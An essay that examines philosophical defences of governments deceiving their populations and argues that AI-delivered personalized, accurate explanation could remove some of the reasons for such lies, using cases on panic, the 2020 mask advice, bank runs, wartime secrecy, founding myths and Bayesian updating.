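# Personalized explanation at scale as an alternative to mass deception

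## What is mass deception for, and what is proposed instead?

Mass deception is the attempt to make a whole population believe something that the speaker thinks is false. A government can do it by lying or by using misleading truths, which are true statements chosen or arranged so that the audience draws a false conclusion. Philosophers have mostly condemned the practice, but a few of the best known have defended it, usually on the ground that it serves the people deceived. Their defence rests on the practical claim that honest means would not bring most people to believe or do what is best.

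Personalized explanation at scale is a proposed alternative to mass deception. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can hold separate conversations with millions of people. They could give each person a tailored explanation, an accurate account of one claim adapted to what that person believes, knows and worries about. If this works, a ruler who says he had no choice but to lie is mistaken. What the explanations would have to achieve depends on the purpose of the lie.

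### The defence of lying to a population

The classic case is the myth of the metals, which Plato has Socrates tell in the *Republic*. Having chosen the rulers of his ideal city and the soldiers who help them, Socrates wants "one noble lie" that will persuade the rulers themselves if possible, and otherwise everybody else. A noble lie now usually means a falsehood that rulers spread among a population for its own good or for social order. In this one, the citizens are told that their upbringing was a kind of dream, and that they and their weapons were really being formed inside the earth until it gave birth to them. They therefore owe the land a child's loyalty and should treat one another as siblings. They are also told that a god mixed gold into the people fit to rule, silver into their helpers, and iron and brass into the farmers and craftsmen. Children usually take after their parents,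 but not always, so the rulers must make farmers of their own iron sons and promote golden children born to the lower classes. The tale supports this rule with an oracle that the city will fall when a man of iron or brass guards it.

Socrates expects the story to make people care more for the city and for each other. Schofield, in *The Noble Lie* (2023), reads it as a charter myth meant to motivate the citizens, especially the rulers, to put the city's well-being first.

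Socrates admits that the lie will take a good deal of persuading, and his companion Glaucon thinks the first generation will never believe it, only their sons and later generations. Shortly before the tale, the two also agree that being deceived about the truth is an evil and that people lose true beliefs only against their will. Paul Shorey, the translator, notes that Plato thought repetition could make the mass of people believe anything. If so, repetition would work just as well for the truth, and stubborn disbelief can't be the reason for lying. The likelier reason is that the plain facts (an official judged your talents and assigned you to a farm) would not make anyone love the city.

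Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, gave the defence a more careful form. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall, and in *Methods of Ethics* Sidgwick asks when a utilitarian may break a rule that everyone else should keep. He compares lying with celibacy. Society can openly permit celibacy because people still want to marry when they know they are free to stay single, but the aversion to lying would fade if everyone came to think lying legitimate. An exception to the rule against lying may therefore be useful only if it is kept secret. Sidgwick concludes that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, and right to teach one group what it would be wrong to teach another. Philosophers call this esoteric morality. He adds that the opinion that secrecy can make an act right should itself be kept fairly secret.

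Sidgwick found all this paradoxical and thought that the cases that most directly pit a secret exception against a public rule must be rare. He said the paradoxes would vanish in a community of enlightened utilitarians, and that they persist because real societies contain "so many different degrees of intellectual and moral development". By his own reasoning, then, the case for secrecy would shrink if somebody found a way to speak to people at each of those degrees.

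Bernard Williams criticized Sidgwick's view as "Government House utilitarianism", a morality fit for colonial administrators. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer defended Sidgwick in *Secrecy in consequentialism* (2010), arguing that anyone who judges acts by their results, as consequentialists do, has to accept some esoteric morality. The Polish version, *Konsekwencjalizm i tajemnica* (2013), discusses four cases. In one, an officer teaches harsh interrogation to a select few and humane treatment to everyone else. In another, a general quietly spares a deserter who has two small children. In a third, a surgeon, certain that no one will find out, kills one patient so that his organs can save four others.

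The remaining case, which concerns charity, comes closest to deceiving a population. Suppose that well-off people ought to give away everything they can do without. If the consequentialist says so publicly, few people will comply, and others may reject ethics altogether because it demands so much. A public standard of a tenth of one's income would raise more money, so he advocates that standard and privately gives more. But if someone asks him in private, and he knows her well enough to be sure she could live up to the higher standard, he should tell her the truth.

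De Lazari-Radek and Singer trace the idea back to Plato. In their version only the rulers know that the myth is false, whereas Plato hoped to convince the rulers too. Hooker, in *Publicity in morality*, a reply to them, notes that they see strong consequentialist reasons for openness in most circumstances. The economist Bryan Caplan, in *Singer and the Noble Lie*, guessed that Singer's public target of 10% of income is a noble lie. This is speculation about a motive, and one of Caplan's readers replied that Singer had merely changed his emphasis. But listeners who know that a speaker accepts esoteric morality have some reason to discount everything he says in public, even when he is sincere.

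### The necessity claim and Bok's test

Plato, Sidgwick and their modern defenders disagree about a good deal, but their arguments for deception all depend on what can be called the necessity claim: the good end cannot be reached without deceiving people, because no honest means would work. Santa Clara University summarizes the utilitarian view of lying as holding that it may even be immoral not to lie when a lie is necessary to maximize benefit or minimize harm.

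The claim has two versions that are easily confused. In the first, people would not accept the truth if they heard it. The charity case is mostly like this, since the audience recoils from the demand. In the second, people would accept the truth and then act on it in a harmful way. The general who spares the deserter has this problem. His soldiers might understand his reasons perfectly and learn from them that fathers of small children can desert without punishment. Better explanation makes this second problem worse. It can help only when people don't understand or don't believe the truth.

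The search for a truthful alternative is central to Sissela Bok's test for lies. Her book *Lying* (1978) starts from a strong presumption against lying and sets an order for examining exceptions. According to Fullinwider's *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, a person tempted to lie first asks whether there is a truthful alternative. After that, she weighs the good and bad the lie would do, the arguments on each side, and the damage to the general practice of truthfulness. She then asks how reasonable people would respond to her reasons. For Bok, even a lie that saves a life is unwarranted if the liar knew that a true statement would have saved it.

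The search for alternatives comes first because liars are poor judges of their own excuses. Fullinwider observes that someone planning a lie easily persuades himself that the cause is good, while the people lied to hardly ever agree. A ruler who begins with the excuse may never look for another way. The temptation is worse with a large and faceless audience. Bok warned of the danger "when one's low opinion of the dupes seems to justify one's lies", in a passage that The New York Review of Books quoted in its 1978 review. One excuse she collected for Lyndon Johnson's misleading peace campaign of 1964 was that the government lacked the time to educate voters about Vietnam. That excuse depends on how long it takes to explain the war to voters, which can change.

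Suppose that a truthful alternative does turn up. What it proves depends on one's moral theory. For a consequentialist the liar loses his excuse, provided that the alternative does at least as well once everything goes into the sum. A little algebra shows what "as well" means. Let L be the number of people whom the lie would bring to the right action and T the number whom an honest explanation would bring, with each such person worth v. Let h be the harm of the lie (to the people misled, and to the trust people place in each other's word) and c the extra cost of explaining. The lie is the better act only if

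Lv − h > Tv − c, which is the same as L − T > (h − c) / v.

When the harm of lying, h, outweighs the effort and expense of explaining, an honest explanation can persuade fewer people than the lie and still be the better choice. If the falsehood itself does little damage and nobody will ever find out, h is close to zero, and the explanation has to persuade at least as many people as the lie. Defenders of esoteric morality are betting that h is small, and rulers who make that bet about a whole population are relying on a great many people not to notice the lie.

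A Kantian does not make this calculation. Kant held that lying is wrong even in extreme cases, such as when a murderer asks where his victim is hiding, and *Lying, Deception and Kant* notes that many people count this as an argument against his theory. Some Kantians are less strict; Christine Korsgaard, for example, would allow a lie in defence against evil. Her exception would not allow a health ministry to deceive people who hesitate over a vaccine, because they are not doing evil. For the Kantian, the lie was wrong with or without an alternative, but having one removes the complaint that the Kantian's honesty leads to deaths. The Kantian will also want to examine the alternative closely, since someone can say only true things and still treat the listener as something to steer.

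### The argument for explaining instead

In the charity case, the speaker gives a tailored explanation to the friend who asks in private. He can be honest with her because he knows her and has time to talk. He uses the convenient standard for the public because he can't do the same with a million strangers. The proposal is that a machine can now give each of them an honest, tailored explanation.

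In short, the argument is that people resist a truth because one broadcast cannot address their different starting points, that an AI system can address each of them accurately and cheaply, and that the lie is therefore unnecessary. With the skipped steps included, the argument has six premises, five of which raise a question that evidence or further argument could settle.

1. People resist the truth in question mainly because they start from different beliefs and worries, and a static message, a text they read once with no chance to reply, cannot meet them all. This depends on which reasons for lying explanation can remove at all, and on when true evidence can bring a doubtful listener round.
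2. An AI system can meet each person's starting point accurately, and doing so persuades more people than one message to everybody. The test is whether answering people's own reasons beats a single good message. Trials of microtargeted political messages, which use data about the recipient to choose or write the text, offer a comparison.
3. The honest explanation does about as much good as the falsehood it replaces. So does an honest explanation persuade as well as a false one? The same machine can tailor lies, after all.
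4. The system can do this cheaply for everyone whom the lie would have reached. Here the question is whether tailored explanation can reach a whole population, including people who never asked for it.
5. The explanation does not amount to deception or manipulation under another name. That turns on when tailoring a true explanation becomes manipulation.
6. Nobody may excuse a lie when honest means would do as much good. This is Bok's rule, and a consequentialist has to accept it too as long as lying does any harm of its own.

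If all six premises hold, the necessity claim is false for the lie in question and the liar has no excuse left. The argument must be tested separately for each lie. It could succeed for a false reassurance about a medicine and fail for the myth of the metals, where premise 1 looks weak because Plato's citizens do not doubt some true account of their birth for lack of a patient teacher. The conclusion also does not imply that a government will choose to explain, since a ruler who lies to keep his job has no interest in the alternative.

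### Four things that "tailoring" can mean

Premise 2 is ambiguous because people use "tailoring" for at least four different practices. We can compare them by how each would explain the claim that a hypothetical vaccine is safe for healthy adults. Suppose that monitoring of ten million doses has found about one serious allergic reaction per 100,000, which a nurse can treat on the spot, and that the disease hospitalizes one in 200 unvaccinated adults each winter.

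To answer a person's reasons, the system first has to ask what they are. If a man says that the company developed the vaccine too fast, the system tells him which stages of testing ran side by side, whether the company skipped any, and how long the monitoring has gone on. If a woman says that her cousin fell ill a week after the injection, she needs to know how often that illness occurs in any given week among people who haven't been injected. Neither answer would help the other person much. If someone raises a worry that is correct, an accurate system has to say so.

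Adjusting an explanation's difficulty or language doesn't change its content. A pharmacist may want the rate with its margin of error. Someone who dislikes decimals can picture a town of 100,000 adults, where about one would have a serious allergic reaction if everyone were vaccinated, and about 500 would go to hospital over the winter if no one were. A third listener needs the same information in Bengali. Good teachers and translators make these adjustments, and it's hard to object to them.

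Choosing which true considerations to stress is riskier. The system might talk to a self-employed plumber about the working days he would lose to the disease, and to a new grandmother about the risk to the baby, and both points could be true and relevant. But it could also leave out the risk of an allergic reaction whenever it predicts that mentioning it would frighten the listener. For a man with a history of severe allergies, that omission would make a true explanation misleading, and explanation was supposed to replace misleading truths.

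Microtargeting usually means fitting a message to someone's personality or demographics, which requires no conversation with them. For example, a system uses data on age, party or personality to predict that one woman is anxious, and sends her a text about the horrors of the disease. It predicts that her neighbour is patriotic, and sends her a text saying that vaccination protects the country. The safety claim may be equally true in both texts, but neither woman has said what bothers her about the vaccine, so neither text is likely to address her concern.

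Premise 2 requires answering people's stated reasons, in language and at a level of difficulty that suits them, but not profiling their personalities. So a trial that finds little gain from matching adverts to voters' traits leaves open whether answering their actual objections would work. A large gain from such matching would not show that anyone had understood anything better.

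## Which reasons for lying to a population can explanation remove?

A perfect explainer would bring anyone who talked with it for long enough to understand and believe an accurate account of the matter. No such system exists, but if it couldn't remove a reason for lying, no real chatbot could either. Even a perfect explainer would need time with each person, and it couldn't control what people do with what they learn.

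Defenders of mass deception give at least eight reasons for it. They say that the matter is too complex to explain, that people distrust the source or start from other beliefs, that people would panic, or that people would understand the truth and then act for themselves, against the common good. They also say that an enemy is listening, that the falsehood itself holds the society together, that there is no time to explain, or that the belief makes itself true, as when a bank fails because people think it will. A single lie may rest on several of these reasons, and the liar has an excuse as long as any of them remains.

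### Complexity, distrust and lack of time

Complexity by itself is a poor reason for saying something false, and personalized explanation removes even that reason. A health ministry that can't teach everyone the statistics of a vaccine trial can still say that the vaccine is safe for healthy adults, which is short and, if the trial went well, true. Only people who won't take the ministry's word need the statistics, and the explainer can take each of them through as much of the evidence as they want, in terms they can follow.

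Some of these doubters hold a belief that an explainer can find and address, like the man who thinks the company developed the vaccine too fast. Others object to the ministry itself, and a chatbot that the ministry runs will share its reputation. Listeners are assumed to believe the perfect explainer, but a real one has to earn their belief. A true statement gives a doubter little reason to change his mind if he thinks he would have heard the same thing had it been false.

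Governments create some of this distrust themselves. The sociologist Lee Clarke recounts in *Panic* (2002) that US Army representatives said destroying the country's chemical weapons could not release any of the chemicals into the environment. Mustard gas and sarin did escape, and after the accidents the representatives said that nearby communities had been in no danger. University of Arizona researchers found that many people don't trust the Army's promises. Clarke worries that they may not believe a true warning of a dangerous leak.

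Lack of time alone is a poor reason to lie, because a lie takes as long to tell as the truth. "There is a fire, leave by the side doors" is as quick as any falsehood, and the explanation can come afterwards. Lying helps only when a short truth would not move people and a short falsehood, such as an exaggerated danger, would. A longer explanation might have worked in that case, and an AI system could deliver it to everyone sooner. If a conversation takes ten minutes, one official would need about 190 years to talk to ten million people in turn, while a system that could hold all the conversations at once would need ten minutes. That would have removed Lyndon Johnson's excuse about Vietnam, but ten minutes may be too long for a coastal town about to be hit by a tsunami. People there need the explanation in advance, through drills and lessons.

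### How often do people panic?

Fear of panic has kept officials quiet in emergencies. During the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the utility's representatives did not tell the public, or even government officials, how serious the situation was. They were trying, in words Clarke quotes, to "ease the level of panic and concern".

Panic in this sense is fear that drives people to reckless attempts to save themselves, often at the expense of others. Researchers who looked for it in disasters have found very little. E. L. Quarantelli co-founded the Disaster Research Center, now at the University of Delaware, which has studied floods, earthquakes and tornadoes since the mid-twentieth century. He told Clarke that he would be hard pressed to cite more than a very few marginal instances of panic from nearly 700 field studies. American researchers who studied the bombed cities of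 Germany and Japan also found little chaos, apart from some uncontrolled flight from the Tokyo firestorm.

When fire broke out at the Beverly Hills Supper Club in Kentucky in 1977, staff told the roughly 1,200 people in its Cabaret Room to leave, and most filed calmly towards the two side exits. Some screamed, pushed or jumped over tables once smoke and flames entered the room, but few fought their neighbours for a way out. In all, 165 people died trying to escape. Clarke blames the layout of the building, and thinks more people would have lived if they had felt a sense of urgency sooner. A reassuring lie would have made things worse by delaying that urgency further.

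This evidence has gaps. Clarke acknowledges that nobody has done a full statistical survey of disasters, and that football stampedes and cases of uncontrolled flight do occur. Quarantelli's remark is an expert's judgement in a letter, unsupported by a published count. The chapter *Common Misconceptions about Disasters* says that panic usually requires several conditions at once: people believe they are about to be trapped in a confined space, the escape routes seem to be closing fast, flight looks like the only way to survive, and nobody is there to help. Better information does little for people in that position, but wider doors and trained staff would help, and neither involves lying.

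Officials who withhold a warning for fear of public panic may be the ones panicking. In *Elites and Panic* (2008), Clarke and Chess drew partly on their research into the 2001 anthrax attacks to argue that elites sometimes fear panic, sometimes cause it and sometimes panic themselves, though they called their argument "evocative, not definitive". The sociologist Kathleen Tierney, quoted in Wikipedia's *Elite panic*, traces elite panic to fear of social disorder, fear of the poor, minorities and immigrants, an obsession with looting, readiness to use deadly force, and action on the basis of rumour. If she is right, an official's forecast of panic is weak evidence that the public would panic. Such a forecast can also lead to deaths. A 2005 note added to *Fear of Fear* (2003), an essay on crisis communication, says that officials and experts who knew the Asian tsunami of December 2004 might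 be coming decided against a warning because they feared panic.

In most disasters, a plain warning can replace the lie without a perfect explainer, because the panic that was supposed to justify the lie was never likely. But we can't infer from research on fires and earthquakes what people do when they have time to think about their own interests. Before the year 2000, when many people expected computers to fail at midnight, Alan Greenspan of the Federal Reserve worried that Americans would rush to withdraw their money from banks, a decision someone could make calmly.

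### Understanding the shortage and still buying masks

A shopper who buys a scarce medical mask gets all its protection, while the harm falls mainly on nurses and patients he will never meet. Let b be the mask's benefit to him, c the harm to other people, and w the weight he gives to their harm compared with his own, from 0 for a complete egoist to 1 for a saint. He buys the mask if

b > wc.

Suppose buying a mask does others five times as much harm (c) as it does the buyer good (b). Anyone who gives others' interests less than one fifth the weight of their own (w < 1/5) will buy, however well they understand the shortage. An explainer can correct people's estimates of b and c, which will stop a considerate shopper who didn't know that nurses were running out of masks. But if people have underestimated how much masks protect them, the correction will raise their estimate of b, and more of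 them will buy.

American officials faced this problem early in 2020. On 29 February the Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, told people on Twitter to stop buying masks. According to Mediaite's *Dr. Fauci Admits Feds Initially Misled About Face Masks*, he wrote that masks were "NOT effective in preventing general public from catching coronavirus", and that everyone was at risk if healthcare providers treating the sick couldn't get them. Anthony Fauci, who directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, told *60 Minutes* that there was "no reason to be walking around with a mask". As CBS News reported in *March 2020* (2020), he granted that masks might block some droplets but said that they gave less protection than people thought, and that wearers tended to touch their faces more.

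On 3 April President Trump announced that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now recommended cloth face coverings in public. The agency had previously discouraged people without symptoms from wearing them. According to PolitiFact, the agency said it had changed its advice after studies of how such people transmit the virus. In June Fauci told TheStreet, a financial news site, that wearing a mask was better than not wearing one, because it could stop the wearer from infecting others and also gave the wearer some protection. He said officials had given the earlier advice because masks were in very short supply and they wanted health workers to have enough.

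In *Why Leaders Lie*, the political scientist John Mearsheimer defines a lie as a statement that the speaker knows or suspects to be false and hopes others will think true. By that definition, whether the mask advice was a lie depends on what Adams and Fauci believed in February and March. Critics take the June interview as a confession that the real reason was supply and that the claim that masks were ineffective was a pretext. Calling masks useless to the public and vital to nurses in the same message also looks odd.

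But those two claims can both be sincere. A nurse who leans over coughing patients all day has more to gain from a mask than someone walking past mostly healthy strangers, and in February officials had less evidence than they did later that people without symptoms were spreading the virus. Adams also openly gave the shortage as a reason in his tweet. A person can believe that masks do little for the public and, because of the shortage, be glad of it. The public record does not establish that either man said something he thought was false, though it supports a charge of overstatement, because Fauci's "no reason" goes further than his own remark about droplets.

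Whatever the officials believed, they had honest alternatives. A writer for Gizmodo Australia suggested that Fauci could have said that masks worked but were in short supply, and that people should leave N95s, which filter best, to doctors and nurses. The inequality above suggests that some people would have bought them anyway. But the same writer says the government was already seizing most masks in shipment. If so, it was rationing them without needing shoppers' goodwill, and had little to gain by playing down their usefulness. Limiting how many each customer may buy doesn't depend on goodwill either. The CDC's advice in April also offered a substitute, cloth masks, which didn't reduce hospitals' supply.

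### A bank run with well-informed depositors

In a bank run, people can damage their common interest without being selfish, when all they want is their own savings back. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig published the standard model in 1983, and *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond 2007) works through it with small numbers.

A hundred depositors each put $1 in a bank. The bank invests the $100 in projects that pay back $2 for every dollar left in until the end, but only $1 for every dollar taken out halfway. Twenty-five depositors will need their money halfway, though nobody knows in advance which ones. The bank promises $1.28 to anyone who withdraws halfway and about $1.81 to anyone who waits. If only the 25 withdraw, the bank pays out $32, the remaining $68 grows to $136, and the other 75 depositors get about $1.81 each.

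More early withdrawals leave less for those who wait:

| Early withdrawals | Paid out halfway | Left for each depositor who waits |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | $32.00 | $1.81 |
| 50 | $64.00 | $1.44 |
| 60 | $76.80 | $1.16 |
| 79 | all $100, which is not enough | nothing |

A depositor who doesn't need her money early and knows every number in this table does best to wait if she expects 25 or even 50 withdrawals. If she expects 60, she does better to take her $1.28 now, since waiting would bring her only $1.16. Withdrawing becomes the better choice once she expects just over 56% of depositors to withdraw. Every depositor can reason this way, so if they all expect a run, they will all withdraw and cause one.

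A perfect explainer could teach a depositor the whole model of bank runs, and she might still join one because she doesn't know what the other depositors will do. Diamond notes that a newspaper story about a bank's poor performance could start a run even if many depositors knew it was inaccurate, because they might expect the rest to act on it. Explanation can still help early on, by correcting a rumour before most people expect a run. Once a run has begun, Diamond says, the bank must convince all depositors that it will stop and ensure they all know the others are convinced. Private conversations can convince each depositor, but they don't create this common knowledge. A reassuring lie has the same problem, since a depositor who believes it still doesn't know whether the others do.

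Policy works better than either. The bank can announce that it will pay no more than 25 people halfway. Anyone who waits is then certain of $1.81, so nobody has a reason to run. But if the number of people who need cash varies, the limit may shut out some of them. Deposit insurance avoids this problem. The government promises to pay depositors what the bank owes them however many withdraw, and its power to tax makes the promise believable. "Your savings are safe" is then true, and the run that might have made it false doesn't start. However, Chicago Booth, the business school, notes that insurance can encourage banks to take excessive risks, because a risky investment no longer frightens depositors away.

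Some economic historians doubt that real runs fit the model. An article from the Cato Institute argues that the theory is based more on myths about American banking than on its history. It says depositors in 1933 ran on banks they thought sound, because they expected Franklin Roosevelt to devalue the dollar and wanted gold while they could get it. If so, insurance payable in dollars would not have calmed them, and neither would an explanation, since they already understood their situation well.

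### Keeping secrets from an enemy

During the First World War, Britain secretly developed an armoured vehicle that its makers called a "landship". *The Bodyguard of Lies*, Dworkin's review of Mearsheimer's book, says that British leaders called the machine a water tank and had "With care to Petrograd" painted on each one in Russian letters to hide that they were going to the Western Front. The government lied to keep the secret from Germany, not because the British public was unintelligent or selfish. Even a perfect explainer could not have removed this reason for lying, because anything the government told forty million people would also have reached Germany.

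This excuse covers fewer lies than governments might like. Mearsheimer divides the lies that leaders tell about foreign affairs into seven types, which Messer (2012), in *Why Leaders Lie*, a review of the book, defines briefly:

- Inter-state lies seek an advantage over another country.
- Fearmongering inflates a threat so that the public will take it seriously.
- Strategic cover-ups hide information that could harm the nation.
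- Nationalist myths improve a country's past.
- Liberal lies present its conduct as devotion to humanitarian norms.
- Social imperialism promotes the interests of one social group.
- Ignoble cover-ups conceal failures.

Mearsheimer sets the last two aside because they don't serve the whole country. Of the others, only inter-state lies and some strategic cover-ups need a foreign audience. Fearmongering is aimed at citizens. Mearsheimer's example of a "noble lie" is Roosevelt's false account in 1941 of a German attack on the destroyer USS Greer, which he told to help bring the United States into the war. Germany already knew what had happened, so Roosevelt's excuse has to be that Americans would not have accepted the real case for fighting, a kind of resistance that explanation might overcome.

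John F. Kennedy's lie about the Cuban missile crisis is harder to classify. He made a secret deal with the Soviet Union over American Jupiter missiles and denied it in public. The Soviets knew about the deal, so the denial kept the truth from everyone else. Mearsheimer thinks Kennedy was right, because the lie helped to avert a possible nuclear war. Dworkin objects that "right" is a moral verdict and that Mearsheimer had promised to ask only whether lies are useful. Even on usefulness, Mearsheimer's book offers limited support, because he says he has no good answer to when each kind of lie is likely to achieve its purpose. He also thinks the lies leaders tell their own citizens are the most dangerous kind of international lie, more likely than lies to other states to backfire and to corrupt life at home.

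When secrecy is necessary, a government can openly refuse to disclose information. Mearsheimer counts concealment, meaning silence about inconvenient evidence, as a form of deception. In one of his examples, the Bush administration did not disclose before the Iraq war that two captured al-Qaeda members had told interrogators that Osama bin Laden had considered an alliance with Saddam Hussein and decided against it. The public did not know that anything was missing. A minister who says "we don't discuss weapons under development" also withholds information, but the public knows that it is being withheld.

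Refusing to answer protects a secret only if it is a general rule. If Kennedy had answered every question about the crisis except the one about the missiles, reporters would have guessed what he was withholding. He would have had to decline to discuss the terms of any negotiation, including those where he had nothing to hide. People will also ask about a strange machine under a tarpaulin when they would not ask about one described as a water tank, so refusal will sometimes protect a secret less well than a lie. In those cases, a consequentialist may still have a case for lying.

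### Could a founding myth survive explanation?

In 1882 the French writer Ernest Renan argued that nations depend on forgetting, and even on historical error. He said that every French citizen should have forgotten the Saint Bartholomew's Day massacre. If he was right, historians endanger the nation, and a machine that explains history accurately to each citizen would endanger it more.

Whether explanation undermines a myth depends on whether people have to believe it happened. In *Historical Truth, National Myths and Liberal Democracy*, Abizadeh (2004) notes that a myth may be an outright falsehood, may embellish the record with details that nobody can confirm or refute, or may leave out facts that would change how people see the rest. In all these cases it binds people together only because they take it for history. But people can also value a myth as a story. Many Jews and Christians don't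 think that certain biblical narratives happened, yet still value them as a guide to conduct and as something they share. An accurate explainer can tell them what historians think without making the stories less valuable to them.

Abizadeh's example of a myth that works only if people believe it is the idea that Hawaii joined the United States voluntarily. The myth helps to justify American authority over the islands. Someone who learns that the United States annexed Hawaii by force loses part of that justification, and may reasonably ask what else justifies American authority there.

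The philosopher David Miller defends useful myths of this kind. He argues that it may not be rational to give up a false belief that supports valuable social relations, provided everyone can take part in the open debate that shapes the national story. Abizadeh replies that sacrifices nobody made can't put later generations in anyone's debt. He also asks how people at the bottom could challenge a story that keeps them there if its truth doesn't count. This reply is persuasive. Miller's condition also makes his position unstable, because somebody in an open debate is bound to ask whether the story is true.

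Some scholars think that even Plato's myth of the metals carries a truth. Rowett (2016), in *Why the Philosopher Kings will believe the Noble Lie*, argues that the story is hard to believe because its message challenges both aristocrats and democrats, rather than because it is false. Barney (2022) explains in an Oxford handout on the *Republic* that Plato reserved his hatred for false beliefs in the soul about the most important matters, and put useful lies in a separate class. A story that is false in its details could still leave people with a true belief.

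Suppose the explainer tells the citizens what the tale stands for. "You are all children of the same earth" then means that the city brought them up together and that they owe one another something. They can accept that without being deceived. The metals become a claim that people differ in their ability to rule and that the city assigns work by ability instead of birth. A farmer can question every part of that claim. He may ask how the officials tested him as a child, or why a talent for ruling gives someone the right to rule him. The explainer would have to give up the god and the oracle that settle the matter in the myth, and what was left might not convince the farmer.

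Rowett's *Democracy relies on lies and necessary fictions* names equal votes and equal capability as modern counterparts to the noble lie. Explanation affects these differently. People are not equally capable, so the truth could weaken any loyalty that depends on believing they are. But an equal vote is a rule, and citizens can agree to it while knowing that some voters are wiser than others. A society that can find such rules and tells its legends as legends has an honest substitute for at least part of what a founding lie provides.

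### The reasons sorted

The table groups the reasons by how the perfect explainer would affect them. Distrust of the source has its own row, separate from differences in belief, because it is harder for a real explainer to remove.

| Group | Reason for lying | What explanation does | Honest means besides explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | The matter is too complex | Gives each person as much detail as he wants | A short true summary |
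| Removed | People start from other beliefs | Addresses the belief that stands in the way | None needed |
| Removed, in most disasters | People would panic | Little is needed, since panic is rare | Plain warnings, more exits, trained staff |
| Reduced | People distrust the source | Helps only if they trust the explainer | A record of honesty, sources the doubter already trusts |
| Reduced | There is no time | Can reach many people at once, but still takes minutes | A brief true warning or order, drills beforehand |
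| Untouched | People would act for themselves | May even increase demand for something scarce | Rationing, purchase limits, substitutes |
| Untouched | The belief makes itself true | Leaves each person unsure what the others will do | Deposit insurance, limits on withdrawals |
| Untouched | An enemy is listening | Informs the enemy as well | Open refusal to disclose, as a general rule |
| Untouched, if the bond needs belief | The falsehood is itself the bond | Dissolves the bond | Legends told as legends, rules that citizens accept knowingly |

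## When can true evidence bring a doubtful listener round?

The same true statement can reasonably convince one person and leave another in doubt if they start from different opinions. Probability theory gives a standard for how much a piece of evidence should change a person's starting opinion. People often fall short of that standard, but a ruler who complains that the public resists the truth may be expecting people to change their minds more than the evidence warrants.

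### The same evidence from different starting points

A listener's prior is the probability she gives a claim before she hears the new evidence. The sums are easiest in odds, meaning the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A prior of 50% is odds of 1, and a prior of 5% is odds of 1/19. The strength of the evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities,

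new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a study of the hypothetical vaccine would come out clean 95% of the time if the vaccine were safe and 5% of the time if it were dangerous. A clean result then has a likelihood ratio of 95/5, or 19.

| Belief that the vaccine is safe | After one clean study | After two independent clean studies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 20% | 83% | 99% |
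| 5% | 50% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1.9% | 27% |

The listener who had no opinion is now nearly certain, while the one who started at 5% has only reached even odds. Both multiplied their odds by 19, so an official would be wrong to call the second listener stubborn. To move further, she needs a second, independent study. Two news reports about the same study count as one piece of evidence. Evidence can persuade any doubtful listener except one who starts at exactly zero.

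### What tailoring can add

Evidence supports a claim by making the alternatives less likely, and people have different alternatives in mind. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that a vaccine is safe, a 70% chance that it causes harm that appears only after a year, and a 10% chance that it often causes reactions within days. One study followed people for two weeks and another for three years. Each was certain to find no harm if the vaccine didn't cause the kind it looked for, and had a 2% chance of missing it if the vaccine did.

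The two-week study raises her confidence only from 20% to 22%, because it would have found no harm even if the late harm were real. The three-year study alone would raise it to 64%. If her neighbour has the same two worries in the opposite proportions, the two-week study raises his confidence to 64% and the three-year study raises it only to 22%. A ministry that broadcasts just one of the studies will persuade one of them and conclude that the other can't be reasoned with.

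A leaflet that reported both studies would bring each listener to about 93%, so with only two worries, a slightly longer leaflet works as well as tailoring. But if the public has forty worries, few people will finish a leaflet that covers them all. A system that first asks a listener about her worries can give her the evidence that matters to her and skip what she already accepts, which would have a likelihood ratio of 1 because she has already counted it. It can also learn of a worry that nobody thought to put in the leaflet. Sometimes it will have no good evidence against that worry, and then an honest answer should leave her no more confident than before, and possibly less.

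### Why reasonable people can move apart

People who agree on what the evidence means always update in the same direction. But the gap between them can still grow, as Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019) point out in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*. In the table above, the listeners at 5% and 0.1% start about 5 percentage points apart, and one clean study leaves them 48 points apart.

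Two people can reason correctly from the same evidence and still change their beliefs in opposite directions if they disagree about what it means. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, imagine two spectators, Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and see that white is winning. Alice believes that Smith is playing white, so she concludes that he is the stronger player, while Bob believes that Smith is playing black and concludes that Jones is stronger.

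Jern and colleagues apply the same idea to a 1979 experiment in which Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of the death penalty two fictional studies, one finding that it deters crime and the other that it does not. Both groups became more convinced of what they already believed. The original researchers blamed biased reasoning, but Jern and colleagues show that people reasoning carefully could also have become more convinced.

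In their example, a supporter of the death penalty is 80% sure that it deters crime and thinks there is an 80% chance that most experts disagree with her. She assumes that each study has a 90% chance of reaching the right answer if the experts are right, but only a 50% chance if they are wrong, because of bias. She then sees two studies, one finding that the death penalty deters crime and one finding that it doesn't. The probability of this split is 18% if the experts are right and 50% if they are wrong. If she is right about deterrence, the experts are probably wrong, and the overall probability of a split is about 44%. If she is wrong, they are probably right, and it is about 24%. The split is therefore evidence for her view, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, and her confidence in deterrence rises from 80% to 88%. For an opponent with the mirror image of her beliefs, it falls from 20%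 to 12%.

Jern and colleagues claim only that the results of the 1979 experiment can't rule out that people reasoned this way. They then ran their own experiment with 417 people, who saw how common four imaginary diseases were and then read two contradictory test results for a patient. Everyone saw the same frequencies, but the test results differed between groups. Depending on the group, a careful reasoner should have become more certain of the first diagnosis, less certain, or neither. When the researchers also asked which test was more likely to be right, 43% of those who should have become more certain did so, compared with 22% in the group whose opinion should not have changed. Without that question, people who should have become more certain most often became less certain. The researchers call this "qualified support" for their theory, which seems fair.

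The theory also has a limit, which Dorst emphasizes in *Rational Polarization*. A standard Bayesian can't predict which way her own opinion will shift, because if she could, she would already have shifted it. She may find that reading mixed evidence on the death penalty has strengthened her view, but she can't expect this in advance. Yet people often can predict such shifts in their own opinions. Dorst argues that this predictable polarization can still be rational, but his account requires giving up part of the standard theory.

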